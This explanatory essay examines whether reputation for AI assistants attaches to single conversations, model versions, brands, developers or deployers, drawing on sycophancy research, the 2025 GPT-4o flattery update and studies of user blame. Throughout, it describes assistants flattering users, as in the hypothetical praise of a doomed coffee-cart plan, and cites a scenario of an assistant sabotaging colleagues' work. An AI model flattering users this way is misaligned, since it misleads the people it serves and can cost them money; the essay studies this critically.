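# Whether reputation attaches to AI model brands, developers or individual conversations

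## What a reputation is and what it could attach to

A reputation is what observers expect of someone's future conduct, based on past conduct. They use it to decide whether to deal with that person. This idea is hard to apply to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Millions of people talk to separate copies of the same model, and a copy without memory keeps nothing when its conversation ends. If one copy gives bad advice, it is not obvious whose reputation should suffer, who would bear the loss, or whether the advice would be better next time. Some assistants now store notes about each user, so a user can build up a history with an assistant that nobody else shares. It is an open question whether these private histories make a model more or less likely to learn to flatter people than a reputation shared by all users does.

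Suppose a user called Ana tells an assistant that she is excited to put her savings into a coffee cart. Her plan assumes about twice as many customers as the street is likely to supply. The assistant calls the plan strong and suggests names for the cart, but doesn't question the customer estimate. Eight months later, the cart has closed and her savings are gone. The conversation no longer exists, and no running copy of the model has any record of Ana. Who now has a worse reputation?

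Whether reputation attaches to a model brand, a developer or a conversation depends partly on what the reputation is for. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe reputation as both a source of information and a sanction. On eBay, feedback from past buyers tells strangers what to expect of a seller, and sellers with strong histories can charge more. On Uber, a low rating may put passengers off a driver, and the company may remove a driver whose rating falls below a set threshold, which gives drivers a reason to drive well.

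The question of what a reputation "attaches to" has three parts. The *target* is the person or thing users change their minds about. The *loss bearer* is whoever loses money, standing or opportunities when opinion falls. The *disciplined party* is whoever changes their conduct because of that loss or the prospect of it.

The Uber driver fills all three roles, and so does the self-employed accountant Ana might have consulted instead. Separate words for the roles are unnecessary when one person fills them all. If the accountant had approved the plan without much scrutiny, Ana would think less of him and tell her friends, he would lose their business, and he would probably check the customer numbers the next time somebody brought him a plan.

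With the assistant, different entities can fill the roles. Ana may blame the product by name. If her friends cancel their subscriptions, the company behind it loses revenue. And if any conduct changes, it may well be that of a later model, which the company trained differently and which never dealt with Ana.

Reputation can still be useful when one party misbehaves and another bears the consequences, as happens in human organisations. A shop loses customers over a rude clerk, but it can retrain the clerk or let him go. The arrangement works to the extent that the party bearing the consequences can control the party that misbehaved. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the corresponding point about legal liability, using a hypothetical in which the law could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart can screen and supervise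 its staff, but it cannot see every intention or watch every act, while the employee can prevent the crime by not committing it. For the same reason, they want the law to be able to reach AI agents directly, and they warn that penalising the wrong AI would not deter the one that did the harm.

A lost customer is a milder penalty than a lawsuit, but the same logic applies. The case for putting pressure on the company is stronger here, because a developer can use training to change its model's dispositions far more than an employer can change a clerk's. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation cannot govern AI agents at all. They base much of their case on the agent's inability to carry the lesson of a sanction forward, but a company that loses customers can do so.

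### The candidates

The smallest thing that could have a reputation is the conversation, or instance, meaning one running copy of a model in one exchange with one user. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the physical instance, which is the hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation on whatever hardware. The hardware is a poor target for Ana's opinion because a provider may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may be serving other people's conversations at the same moment. The boundary of the virtual instance can also be unclear, since some products switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through an exchange. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to a virtual entity bound to the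 thread of the conversation, while Beckmann and Butlin still favor the virtual instance even where the model changes. Ana does not need to settle that dispute, because she sees one continuous chat, and a reputation needs only something that observers can pick out and talk about.

The conversation differs from the larger candidates because the model is stateless, meaning that it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Training fixes a very large set of numbers, the weights, and the company runs those same weights for everybody. Nothing that Ana types changes them. The replies fit her case because the software feeds the model the text of the conversation so far, its context, each time the model produces more text. When she starts a new conversation, the model receives a new context that doesn't include the old one. The company may keep a transcript, and may use a click on the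 thumbs-down button to help train a later version, but it does so after the conversation.

With memory, the software saves text about Ana, perhaps that she is new to business and once planned a coffee cart, and adds it to the model's context in later conversations. The model's weights don't change, and the text doesn't appear in other users' conversations.

The next candidate in size is the model version, a released set of trained weights with its own name, such as GPT-4o. It seems a natural bearer of reputation because every conversation with the same weights draws on the same dispositions, so Ana's bad experience is some evidence about what other users will get. In practice, though, one name can cover several sets of weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, mentions five major updates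 to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update within days of releasing it. A user who formed an opinion of "GPT-4o" that weekend was judging weights that were no longer in use by the middle of the week, although the name stayed the same.

The brand is the product name, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that stays the same while versions change. It is probably the word Ana would use when she tells the story. A brand has no conduct of its own to correct, so it can be a target but never a disciplined party. The developer is the company that trains the model. It has revenue to lose and decides what the next version learns, so it is the only candidate that could plausibly fill all three roles at once, as the accountant did.

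The deployer, a company that offers somebody else's model to its own customers, sits outside this ladder. It usually adds its own instructions. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, such a company sets up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints and withholds the answer. (OpenAI calls this company the "developer"; here that word always means the firm that trains the model.) If Ana had used an assistant inside her bank's app, the bank might be the only name she knew. The bank could rewrite its instructions or change supplier, but it could not normally retrain the model. A different name on the screen does not guarantee a different model, so two deployers can have very different reputations for the same model. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Hu and colleagues cite, found that most of the agent products it covered run on just three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

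### Flattery and tailoring

The fault in Ana's case is flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy. It means telling users what they want to hear when that is inaccurate or against their interests. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who used false accusations for personal gain. That older meaning assumes a motive, but the definition here depends only on what the user is told and how it harms her.

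A definition of sycophancy also has to cover more than false statements. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition of it as a model's tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This works well when a user insists on a wrong date, but less well in Ana's case, because "this is a strong plan" was a judgement about an uncertain venture, and careful people might have disagreed. The assistant's failure was that it never questioned the customer numbers.

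Not every accommodation is flattery. If the assistant remembers that Ana is a beginner and explains cash flow without jargon, she gets the same substance in a form she can use. If it agrees with her plan because she dislikes criticism, she gets worse substance. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a rule that separates the two. A response counts as sycophantic only if three conditions hold together:

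- the user has given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of herself;
- the response moves towards that cue;
- the movement damages the response's grounding in truth and evidence, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or a needed correction unsaid.

Praise for the coffee cart meets all three conditions. Using plain language for a beginner fails the second, because under their rule a change of style is not a move towards the user's view.

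The difficult cases are in between. Suppose the assistant knows that Ana dislikes criticism, so it mentions the customer numbers gently, in the last line, after four paragraphs of encouragement. Li and colleagues don't count tone alone against the assistant, but they recognise that validation and hedging can replace a correction. Whether that happened here depends on what Ana could reasonably take away from the answer. They have so far tried their rule only in a pilot of 48 items, so we don't yet know how consistently people would apply it to a case like this.

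Batzner and colleagues show that this problem also affects how sycophancy is measured. One common test gives the model a persona ("I am a 38 year old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT") and checks whether its answers change. They may change because the model is flattering the user or because a doctoral student needs a different answer from a schoolchild, and researchers using the test can mistake one for the other. None of the studies they reviewed asked people whether the responses seemed sycophantic. One research group replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of a paper, and Batzner and colleagues recommend such terms when no human has judged the output.

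Later work partly answers this complaint. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first decide whether a user's claim deserves agreement, and then count only "inappropriate agreement" as a fault. Their automated grader matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 examples. This is good evidence that informed people can tell appropriate from inappropriate agreement, and that an automated grader can reproduce their judgments. It doesn't show whether ordinary users notice flattery, which matters a great deal for reputation. Ana was pleased with the advice for months, and would have rated it highly if asked in the first week.

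### Where flattery comes from

A model can flatter Ana for two reasons. If training rewarded agreeable answers, the flattery is learned, and every user encounters it because the tendency is in the weights. The flattery may instead come from something in the context, such as a stored note that Ana takes criticism badly. A user without such a note would have received a franker answer.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a real case of the first kind and may also involve the second slightly. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases it also saw memory make the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

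Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the two origins in separate experiments. To study training, they took one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and had an automated judge reward its answers according to written criteria for values such as supportiveness or social harmony. Criteria that emphasised a value produced inappropriate agreement in 39.88% of test answers on average, against 36.93% for criteria that favoured its opposite. To study context, they left 14 finished models unchanged and placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. We can't conclude from these figures that context matters more than training, because the training result comes from a brief run on one small model, with values picked because they seemed likely to produce the effect, and the context result comes from invented users and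 purpose-built questions.

The distinction matters because a damaged reputation can have an effect only through somebody's decisions. A company that fears losing Ana can change what it rewards in training, what standing instructions it gives the model, or what its memory feature saves about her. Most tests examine the finished model instead. Of the five approaches that Batzner and colleagues list, four vary what the model receives (a persona, an "are you sure?", a misleading keyword, a misleading image), and the fifth uses a second model to grade. *OP-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for assistants with memory, likewise supplies user profiles and plausible but false memories and scores how far the model gives way. Such tests can show how a finished model treats Ana once it has her profile, but not whether a company that profits from her return will train its next model to praise her more.

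The two origins are connected, however. In the profile experiment, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Each model received profiles from the same set, so the difference must come largely from the models and how their developers built them. A developer could therefore reduce even the flattery that a user's stored profile sets off, or let it grow, depending on its incentives.

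## Whether a single conversation can have a reputation

Ana's conversation is the smallest candidate for a reputation, and Hu and colleagues argue in detail that nothing like it can have one. They write about AI agents that people meet online and might trust with a purchase or a bank transfer. Some researchers want to give such agents track records, much as eBay does for sellers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), for example, describes reputation as an asset that gives agents an economic incentive to be reliable and truthful, because damaging it would reduce their future earnings. Hu and colleagues reject this idea. Most of their reasons also apply to an assistant that discusses coffee carts, though it is simpler than an agent that moves money.

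### The argument against

Their argument joins the two functions of reputation, information and sanction, into one loop: conduct shapes the record, and the prospect of a bad record shapes later conduct. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that the loop needs:

- *Persistent identity*: whoever earned the rating is still there when somebody relies on it.
- *Behavioural continuity*: past conduct predicts later conduct.
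- *Iteration*: the same parties expect to deal with each other again.
- *Memory*: both the rated party and the community keep a record of what happened, including any punishment.
- *Observability*: third parties can see the conduct or get reliable reports of it.
- *Sensitivity to sanctions*: a loss of standing costs the rated party enough to change its conduct.
- *Costly identity*: starting again under a new name is expensive.
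- *Social learning*: others notice what happened to the offender and adjust their own behaviour.

People meet these conditions, at least roughly, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to their having bodies. Someone who cheats is still the same person with the same face the next day, and being shunned hurts them.

Hu and colleagues argue that AI agents lack this foundation for four reasons. First, an operator can change an agent's weights, instructions, tools or stored notes while keeping its name. Second, new instructions can give the agent a very different character. In one experiment they cite, assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Third, the agent retains information only in notes that an operator can wipe or edit. Fourth, an operator can easily copy an agent, and so can replace a punished one with an identical copy in seconds.

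An AI agent's parts can be swapped and the agent can be copied freely, which undermines persistent identity and costly identity. Because its persona is also fluid, past conduct becomes a poor guide to future conduct, so repeated dealings and careful observation lose much of their value. Detachable memory and free copying together defeat memory, sensitivity to sanctions and social learning. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a "virtual jail", in which an operator writes into an agent's context that it has served time for misconduct. The agent may well produce contrite text and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the context.

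They conclude that a rating attaches to an agent's name, but its conduct depends on a configuration that can change while the name stays the same. They want constraints and live monitoring instead of ratings, along with cryptographic proof of an agent's configuration, so that any change to it would reset the agent's rating.

They call all eight conditions necessary, so the failure of any one would be enough to establish their conclusion. The argument therefore depends on whether the conditions really are necessary, and at least two of them, sensitivity to sanctions and costly identity, seem to demand more than a working reputation needs.

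### Ana's conversation and the eight conditions

Ana used an ordinary chatbot that kept no memory between chats. While the chat was open, it met some of the conditions on a small scale: identity, because she was dealing with one continuous thread; memory, because each reply could draw on what she had already written; and iteration, because she could press the assistant again if an answer disappointed her. All three ended with the conversation, because nothing remained that could deal with her or anybody else again. If she had saved the thread and reopened it eight months later, the software could have fed the old text back to the model, and she could have complained to it. But her complaint would have affected only that thread.

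The requirement that an identity be hard to replace is even further from being met, since a new conversation takes one click. An eBay seller who drops a bad name does so to escape his record, but a chatbot starts over because users like Ana open new chats, whether the last one went well or badly.

Social learning fails because copies running at the same time don't receive one another's contexts. If Ana had written that the advice had ruined her, the copy talking to her neighbour would have carried on as before.

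Sensitivity to sanctions is harder to judge. Hu and colleagues say that exclusion must hurt, and they cite brain-imaging research in which social exclusion activated a region that also responds to physical pain. Deterrence doesn't seem to require pain. A shop that loses customers may retrain its staff, and we can predict that without asking whether the shop feels anything. An open conversation may meet this looser standard for a while. If Ana writes that she will cancel her subscription unless the assistant stops cheering and checks her numbers, the next reply will probably be more critical. But the change comes from her words in the context and lasts only as long as the context does.

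Behavioural continuity and observability are less of a problem, because copies of the same model version behave alike. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) examined how models handle mistakes and misunderstandings over four turns of conversation, including when the user asks a question that has no solution. Each model was unreliable in its own characteristic way. The differences between models in the experiment with user profiles are consistent with this. Ana's neighbour can therefore learn something from her experience if he uses the same version, but he learns about the version, because he will never encounter her conversation.

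Even a single version of a model does not always behave consistently. Hu and colleagues cite research in which therapy-style and philosophical exchanges made models drift from their trained assistant character about seven times faster. A user who spends an afternoon talking about her worries may see rather different behavior from what a reviewer saw in a ten-minute test.

On observability, Hu and colleagues draw on a result by Nowak and Sigmund about when people will help strangers who may never repay them. Such helping can last only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the other person's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient. If c is 1 and b is 4, people must know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time. For Ana's conversation, q is close to zero, because nobody else took part in it and no later user could meet it. For the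 model version, q can be much higher, because many users see similar replies and can post them, and a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times.

### What happens when new names are free

Hu and colleagues call costly identity "formally necessary", based on a proof by Friedman and Resnick (2001) in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Friedman and Resnick wrote about internet forums and auction sites, where people could change their names with a few keystrokes. They describe a woman who faked an eating disorder in an online support group. When the members found out and drove her away, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another.

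In their model, strangers meet in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. At the end of every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can look up what a player has done under their current name, but anyone can take a new name for free. If names were permanent, players could punish cheats and cooperation would be nearly complete. With free names, a cheat can come back looking like an innocent newcomer.

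Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation can survive when players can change names, although Hu and colleagues say that it "collapses". It can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which in the model means that established players sometimes cheat them, even if they have done nothing wrong, and they cooperate anyway. Established players then have a reason to protect their good names, because changing names would mean being treated as newcomers again. When the population is large and mistakes are rare, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the chance that a player leaves in each round, and no other equilibrium does appreciably better. For players who stay ten rounds on average, the payoff is about 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names.

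Dues don't work for Ana's conversation, however. A newcomer accepts poor treatment because better treatment will follow, but her conversation has no later partners who could provide it. Friedman and Resnick's proofs assume that fewer than 30% of players leave in each round, whereas a conversation deals with one user and then ends. They also consider charging an entry fee for each new name, and issuing each person a single permanent pseudonym per community, but both remedies require a player who continues after the encounter.

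Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that the desire for esteem still disciplines people who use pseudonyms, although they can limit the damage of a bad reputation by changing names or keeping audiences apart. This is plausible because each pseudonym belongs to a person who wants esteem. In Ana's case, the party that stands behind the conversation and outlasts it is the company.

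### When honesty pays

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies the problem of easily replaced names to AI agents that sell services and handle other people's money. In its model, an agent's reputation consists of how good its ratings are and how long a record supports them. Better ratings and a longer record bring in more business. In each period the agent can do the job honestly for a fee, or take what it can and start again from a worse position.

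Honesty pays only if the value of keeping the reputation is at least as great as the one-time gain from cheating, plus the value of starting again, less the cost of the reset. Leaving out an optional deposit that cheats would forfeit, we can write the condition as:

f·v − c + β·V(keep) ≥ θ·v − κ + β·V(restart)

Here v is the volume of business the reputation attracts, f is the fee per unit of business, and c is the cost of doing the job well. θ is the share of the business the agent could steal, and κ is the cost of the reset. V is the value of all future business from a given position, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives the next period compared with this one.

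In some of their illustrative figures, whether cheating is profitable depends heavily on the agent's patience. Suppose the agent earns a 6% fee and could steal 70% of the money it handles, and that each transaction barely changes its reputation. If β is 0.95, an endless stream of fees is worth 120% of one period's business, so honesty is more profitable. If β is 0.90, the stream is worth only 60%. With their baseline reset cost, cheating then becomes profitable once the agent handles more than about 45% of its maximum possible business. A good reputation can therefore increase the temptation to cheat, because it brings in more money to steal as well as more fees to lose.

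Gatta and colleagues also find that, other things equal, forcing an established agent to restart under a new name deters cheating more than letting it continue under its damaged one. This is compatible with Friedman and Resnick's result, though the two may seem to conflict. Cheating is attractive when the agent can keep much of its future business afterward. It can do so if customers trust its new name at once, or if its long record under the old name still carries some weight after one bad rating.

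For Ana's conversation, nearly every term in the condition is zero. The conversation earns no fee and has no future business to protect, and a replacement costs nothing, so reputation gives it no reason to be honest. For the company, the terms are large. To escape a bad reputation, it would have to abandon a famous product name and win its customers back under an unknown one. Renaming a model version is much cheaper, but users who know the product as ChatGPT or Claude would still connect the new version with the old one. Gatta and colleagues confine their question to agents with no persistent, accountable person or firm behind them, so their warning applies far more to anonymous software trading on a blockchain than to an assistant sold under a company's name.

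### Companies and operators

The obvious objection to Hu and colleagues is that companies have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation rests on people who do have bodies: shareholders lose wealth, executives may face prosecution, and employees lose their jobs. This is a reasonable defence of their claim about agents, but by the same reasoning the AI developer that sold Ana the assistant can have a reputation, just as an airline can, because it also has shareholders, executives and employees who can suffer these losses.

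Hu and colleagues give a related answer to people who point out that product reviews work. They say that manufacturers are accountable for defects and that the goods themselves stay the same. Only the second reason distinguishes ordinary goods from a consumer chatbot. A known company stands behind both, but a chatbot can change while keeping its name, as GPT-4o did. This makes the chatbot's reputation less informative, but the company still has a reason to care about it.

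A second objection is that we can simply hold the operator to account. Hu and colleagues accept this in part, and describe three levels at which human responsibility fades:

- At the first level, an identifiable operator runs the service and can bear the consequences. They place today's API services here, meaning those that let other firms' software use a model.
- At the second, agents delegate to other agents, and the human at the end of the chain takes the blame without understanding or controlling much of what happened. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this person, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.
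- At the third, nobody is responsible. Their examples include agents that other agents created, and abandoned agents that are still running.

They expect agents to move towards the second and third levels, and use this to argue against relying on operators. If they are right, this is a serious problem for agents that trade with one another. The problem doesn't apply to a consumer chatbot sold by a known company, which belongs at their first level, where they accept that a sanction has a target. For such a chatbot, their argument supports only the narrower claims that a conversation can't hold the reputation and that the name that does may hide changes in the model.

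The bank's app is a less clear case. If Ana had used an assistant there, the bank might have taken the blame for flattery that another company had trained into the model. This resembles the second level, with a firm absorbing the blame. Whether users do blame the company whose name they see in the app is an empirical question.

### Trust inside one conversation

One could also argue that a conversation can have a reputation because a long chat is a small repeated game, in which Ana decides after each reply whether to rely on the next. Trust can change this quickly. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction tasks. Their average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 when it delivered materials successfully and fell to 57.0 when it failed. After it apologised with a sad face, trust recovered to 65.6. However, bad advice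 is often harder to notice than a robot's failure to deliver materials.

A chatbot's standing with a user depends on what it does within the chat, as *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) shows. Each of 120 people had a single sitting of about 15 minutes with a chatbot that made small talk, told them something false about food or sleep, and chatted a little more. Then the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected the error. All three corrections worked about equally well on people's beliefs, but people who heard the correction from the original chatbot rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the web page's. Sen and Lee collected these ratings only at the end, so we can't tell how far trust fell after the error or whether it recovered.

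In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether an assistant's standing with users depends on its accuracy. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers varied how often the assistant argued for the correct answer. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, they relied on a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, and the researchers found no advantage for an accurate track record.

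Ana had no feedback for eight months. In the chat she had only the assistant's manner to go on, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, though this doesn't prove that flattery caused it. They also found that reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Friedman and Resnick's dues require established players to distrust newcomers until they have earned a good name, but people seem to trust each new assistant from the start. This further weakens the threat of losing a good name.

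In these two chatbot studies, users' trust had no influence on whether the chatbot's statements were true. Jones and colleagues assigned the assistant a position to argue, and Sen and Lee planned the error and the correction in advance. A commercial chatbot can respond more freely, so Ana's doubts could have improved its next answer, or made it worse if she had been wrong and it had agreed with her anyway.

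If she had caught the mistake during the chat and stopped trusting the assistant, her opinion would have been about that conversation for perhaps an hour. If she had cancelled a subscription, the company would have lost the income, not the conversation. She could have corrected the conversation only until she closed the window, and any lasting correction after that would have had to come from the company.

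## Which name users hold responsible

If Ana had used the assistant in her bank's app, she could have blamed the bank, the company that trained the model, AI in general, or herself. Who bore the loss would have depended on whom she blamed. If she blamed the bank and closed her account, the company that could retrain the model might never have heard about it. If she decided that no AI deserved her trust, she would also have avoided assistants that might have flagged her customer numbers as doubtful. If she blamed herself, no company would have lost anything.

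Researchers have mostly studied blame by describing an invented failure and asking people straight afterwards who was responsible. The answers are indirect evidence about reputation, because people can blame a company and still use its products. In *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis*, Torkestani and Mansouri (2026) reviewed research on AI failures and the firms behind them, and concluded that it supports claims about immediate reactions, such as blame and lost trust, better than claims about lasting reputation or sales.

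### The company in front of the customer

YouGov asked more than 18,000 people in 17 markets who was most to blame when a chatbot gives wrong information. Most (54%) chose the company using the chatbot, while 26% chose the chatbot's developer. Only 3% chose the customer, and another 3% said nobody was to blame. The poll is undated, but it refers to a recent case in which an airline's chatbot promised a passenger a discount he couldn't have. This is apparently the Air Canada dispute, which a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024.

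On these figures, Ana would probably blame the bank. But YouGov's examples were chatbots that misinformed people about matters on which the organisation is the natural authority, such as fares and city policies, and a bank is not an authority on how many people will buy coffee on a particular street. Some respondents may also have taken "the developer" to mean a contractor who built the chatbot for the company, rather than a firm like OpenAI or Google that trained the underlying model.

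Experiments suggest that customers blame the company partly because they don't hold chatbots responsible. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Pavone, Meyer-Waarden and Munzel (2023) ran three experiments on customer service failures and found that customers blamed the company more when a chatbot failed them than when a human employee did. Customers didn't think the chatbot had intentions or control over what happened, whereas a human employee can take some of the blame. Pavone and colleagues suggest that giving a chatbot humanlike visual features may reduce the blame on the company, which is slightly worrying because those features don't improve the chatbot's advice.

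YouGov also found that 71% of respondents across all markets thought companies should generally be responsible for wrong information from their chatbots, compared with 76% for mistakes by customer service staff and 79% for errors on their websites. These results are compatible with the experiments, though they seem to point the opposite way. YouGov asked whether a company should be responsible for a mistake at all, whereas the experiments compared how much people blamed it after something had gone wrong. For example, someone can think an airline should be responsible for its clerk's mistake and still be angry mainly with the clerk.

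Whether the customer had a choice also matters. Castillo, Canhoto and Said (2024), in *When AI-chatbots disappoint*, interviewed 39 people and then ran two experiments. People blamed the company more when it had forced them to use a chatbot, partly because the service fell further short of their expectations. Ana chose to ask an assistant about her coffee cart, so she might blame the company less than a customer who couldn't reach a human would.

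In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants who read about a developer held it causally responsible even when the AI played the leading part in causing the harm. Adding a developer to the story lowered their ratings of the human user and left their ratings of the AI almost unchanged. Participants judged developers who had ignored evaluation results for profit similarly to those who had never run the evaluations.

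In the bank's app, however, Ana may never see the developer's name. Her complaint could then reach the developer only through the bank, which could threaten to change supplier. That threat works only if the bank can trace the lost customers to flattery, which is difficult because they may have liked the advice at the time.

### When people blame the AI itself

Some people blame the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. Each participant read two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. They divided 100% of the fault among the AI system, the company deploying it, the person using it and the victim.

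Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Blaming the AI was much more common for the lost data (37% of verdicts) than for the weight-loss plan (under 10%). In the researchers' scenarios, the company helped cause the data loss but not the harm from the weight-loss plan, so people seem to have blamed the AI more often when they also had grounds to blame the company. Whether participants thought everyday AI systems had minds made little difference.

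Next, Nguyen and colleagues told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had started with identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They did three different things with the AI's 15%:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
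| Gave all of it to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled up the other shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved fault away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If we think a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, only the top row is right. Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 71 failed that standard because some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. A more lenient standard is to scale up the three parties' shares in proportion, which keeps their relative sizes the same. Even by that standard, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 verdicts.

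Blame aimed at "the AI" should therefore be treated as distinct from blame aimed at the company. Some people who stop blaming the AI blame the person it harmed instead, and Ana might likewise blame herself. The evidence is limited because the jurors were judging strangers and moved the blame because an experimenter told them to. Nguyen and colleagues also treated the deployer and the developer as one party, because the two can divide the costs by contract, so their results don't show whether people would blame the deployer or the developer.

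*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports interviews with 34 people aged 18 to 29, who saw pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. When a chatbot posed as an authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When it concealed how it had reached an answer, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. When it flattered the user with an inflated guess at their IQ, six held the user responsible, partly because they thought people shouldn't trust praise so readily. Participants recognised this flattery as manipulative 25 times, and in eight of those cases they still preferred the flattering reply.

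The sample was small and young, and some participants couldn't decide whom to blame. One thought that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people respond to chatbots' apologies, also found that its participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. Users can tell these parties apart, but they don't agree on which is at fault.

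### Judging all AI by one assistant

Ana might also stop trusting AI advice altogether. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested for this kind of generalisation in two experiments. In the first, about 720 people read about an unnamed office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues' work suffered. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

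Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind in general, were to behave immorally. The second experiment, with 684 people, used almost the same story. This time the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The group ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Group rated | After ordinary conduct | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
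| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's wrongdoing damaged people's opinion of the whole group, with no statistically significant difference between chatbot and human assistants. The double standard appeared only in the second experiment, where Ezal the AI made people think worse of AIs in general, while Ezal the human had no detectable effect on their opinion of humanity.

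Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans vary. This is plausible, but three things changed between the experiments, and we can't tell which mattered: the assistant was given a name, the groups became broader, and everyone rated both groups. The double standard is also a difference in how far opinion moved. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, people still expected less immoral behaviour from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15).

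*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found a similar pattern with ordinary errors. Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services such as allocating benefits, people generalised from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more readily than from one person's failure to other people. Generalising this way is partly justified with AI assistants, since two products with different names may run on the same model.

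However, neither set of experiments shows that people would ignore brand names if they were given them. Ezal belonged to no company and had no rival product, so participants couldn't think less of one developer's assistant but not another's. The misconduct was also obvious and deliberate, unlike the praise for Ana's coffee cart. People who use several assistants and know which one flattered them have much more information for deciding which to blame.

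### How ChatGPT users detect and explain flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied what users write without being asked by researchers. They searched r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, for 73 words related to flattery and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. More than 54,000 people wrote these posts and comments.

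Many users recognized flattery by its stock phrases, such as praise for an "excellent" question at the start of every reply. Others tested for it. One person who relied on ChatGPT while building a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported them anyway. Ana could have done this by doubling her customer estimate again to see whether the assistant objected. Another user posed as someone irrational and hostile, and ChatGPT accepted the character's account uncritically. Users also asked the same question in different tones to see whether the answer changed.

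Users had better evidence about where the fault lay when they compared models or versions. Some gave Claude or Gemini the same request they had given ChatGPT and got criticism instead of praise. This gave them a reason to blame ChatGPT in particular rather than AI in general. Others compared versions of ChatGPT, which suggested that an update was the cause.

Comparing versions from memory is unreliable. One user recalled that GPT-4o was objective in April 2025 and that versions after May were too agreeable. But OpenAI's update that was widely criticized for flattering users came out in late April. The user may have noticed a later change or got the dates wrong, and the versions shared a name, which made this hard to check.

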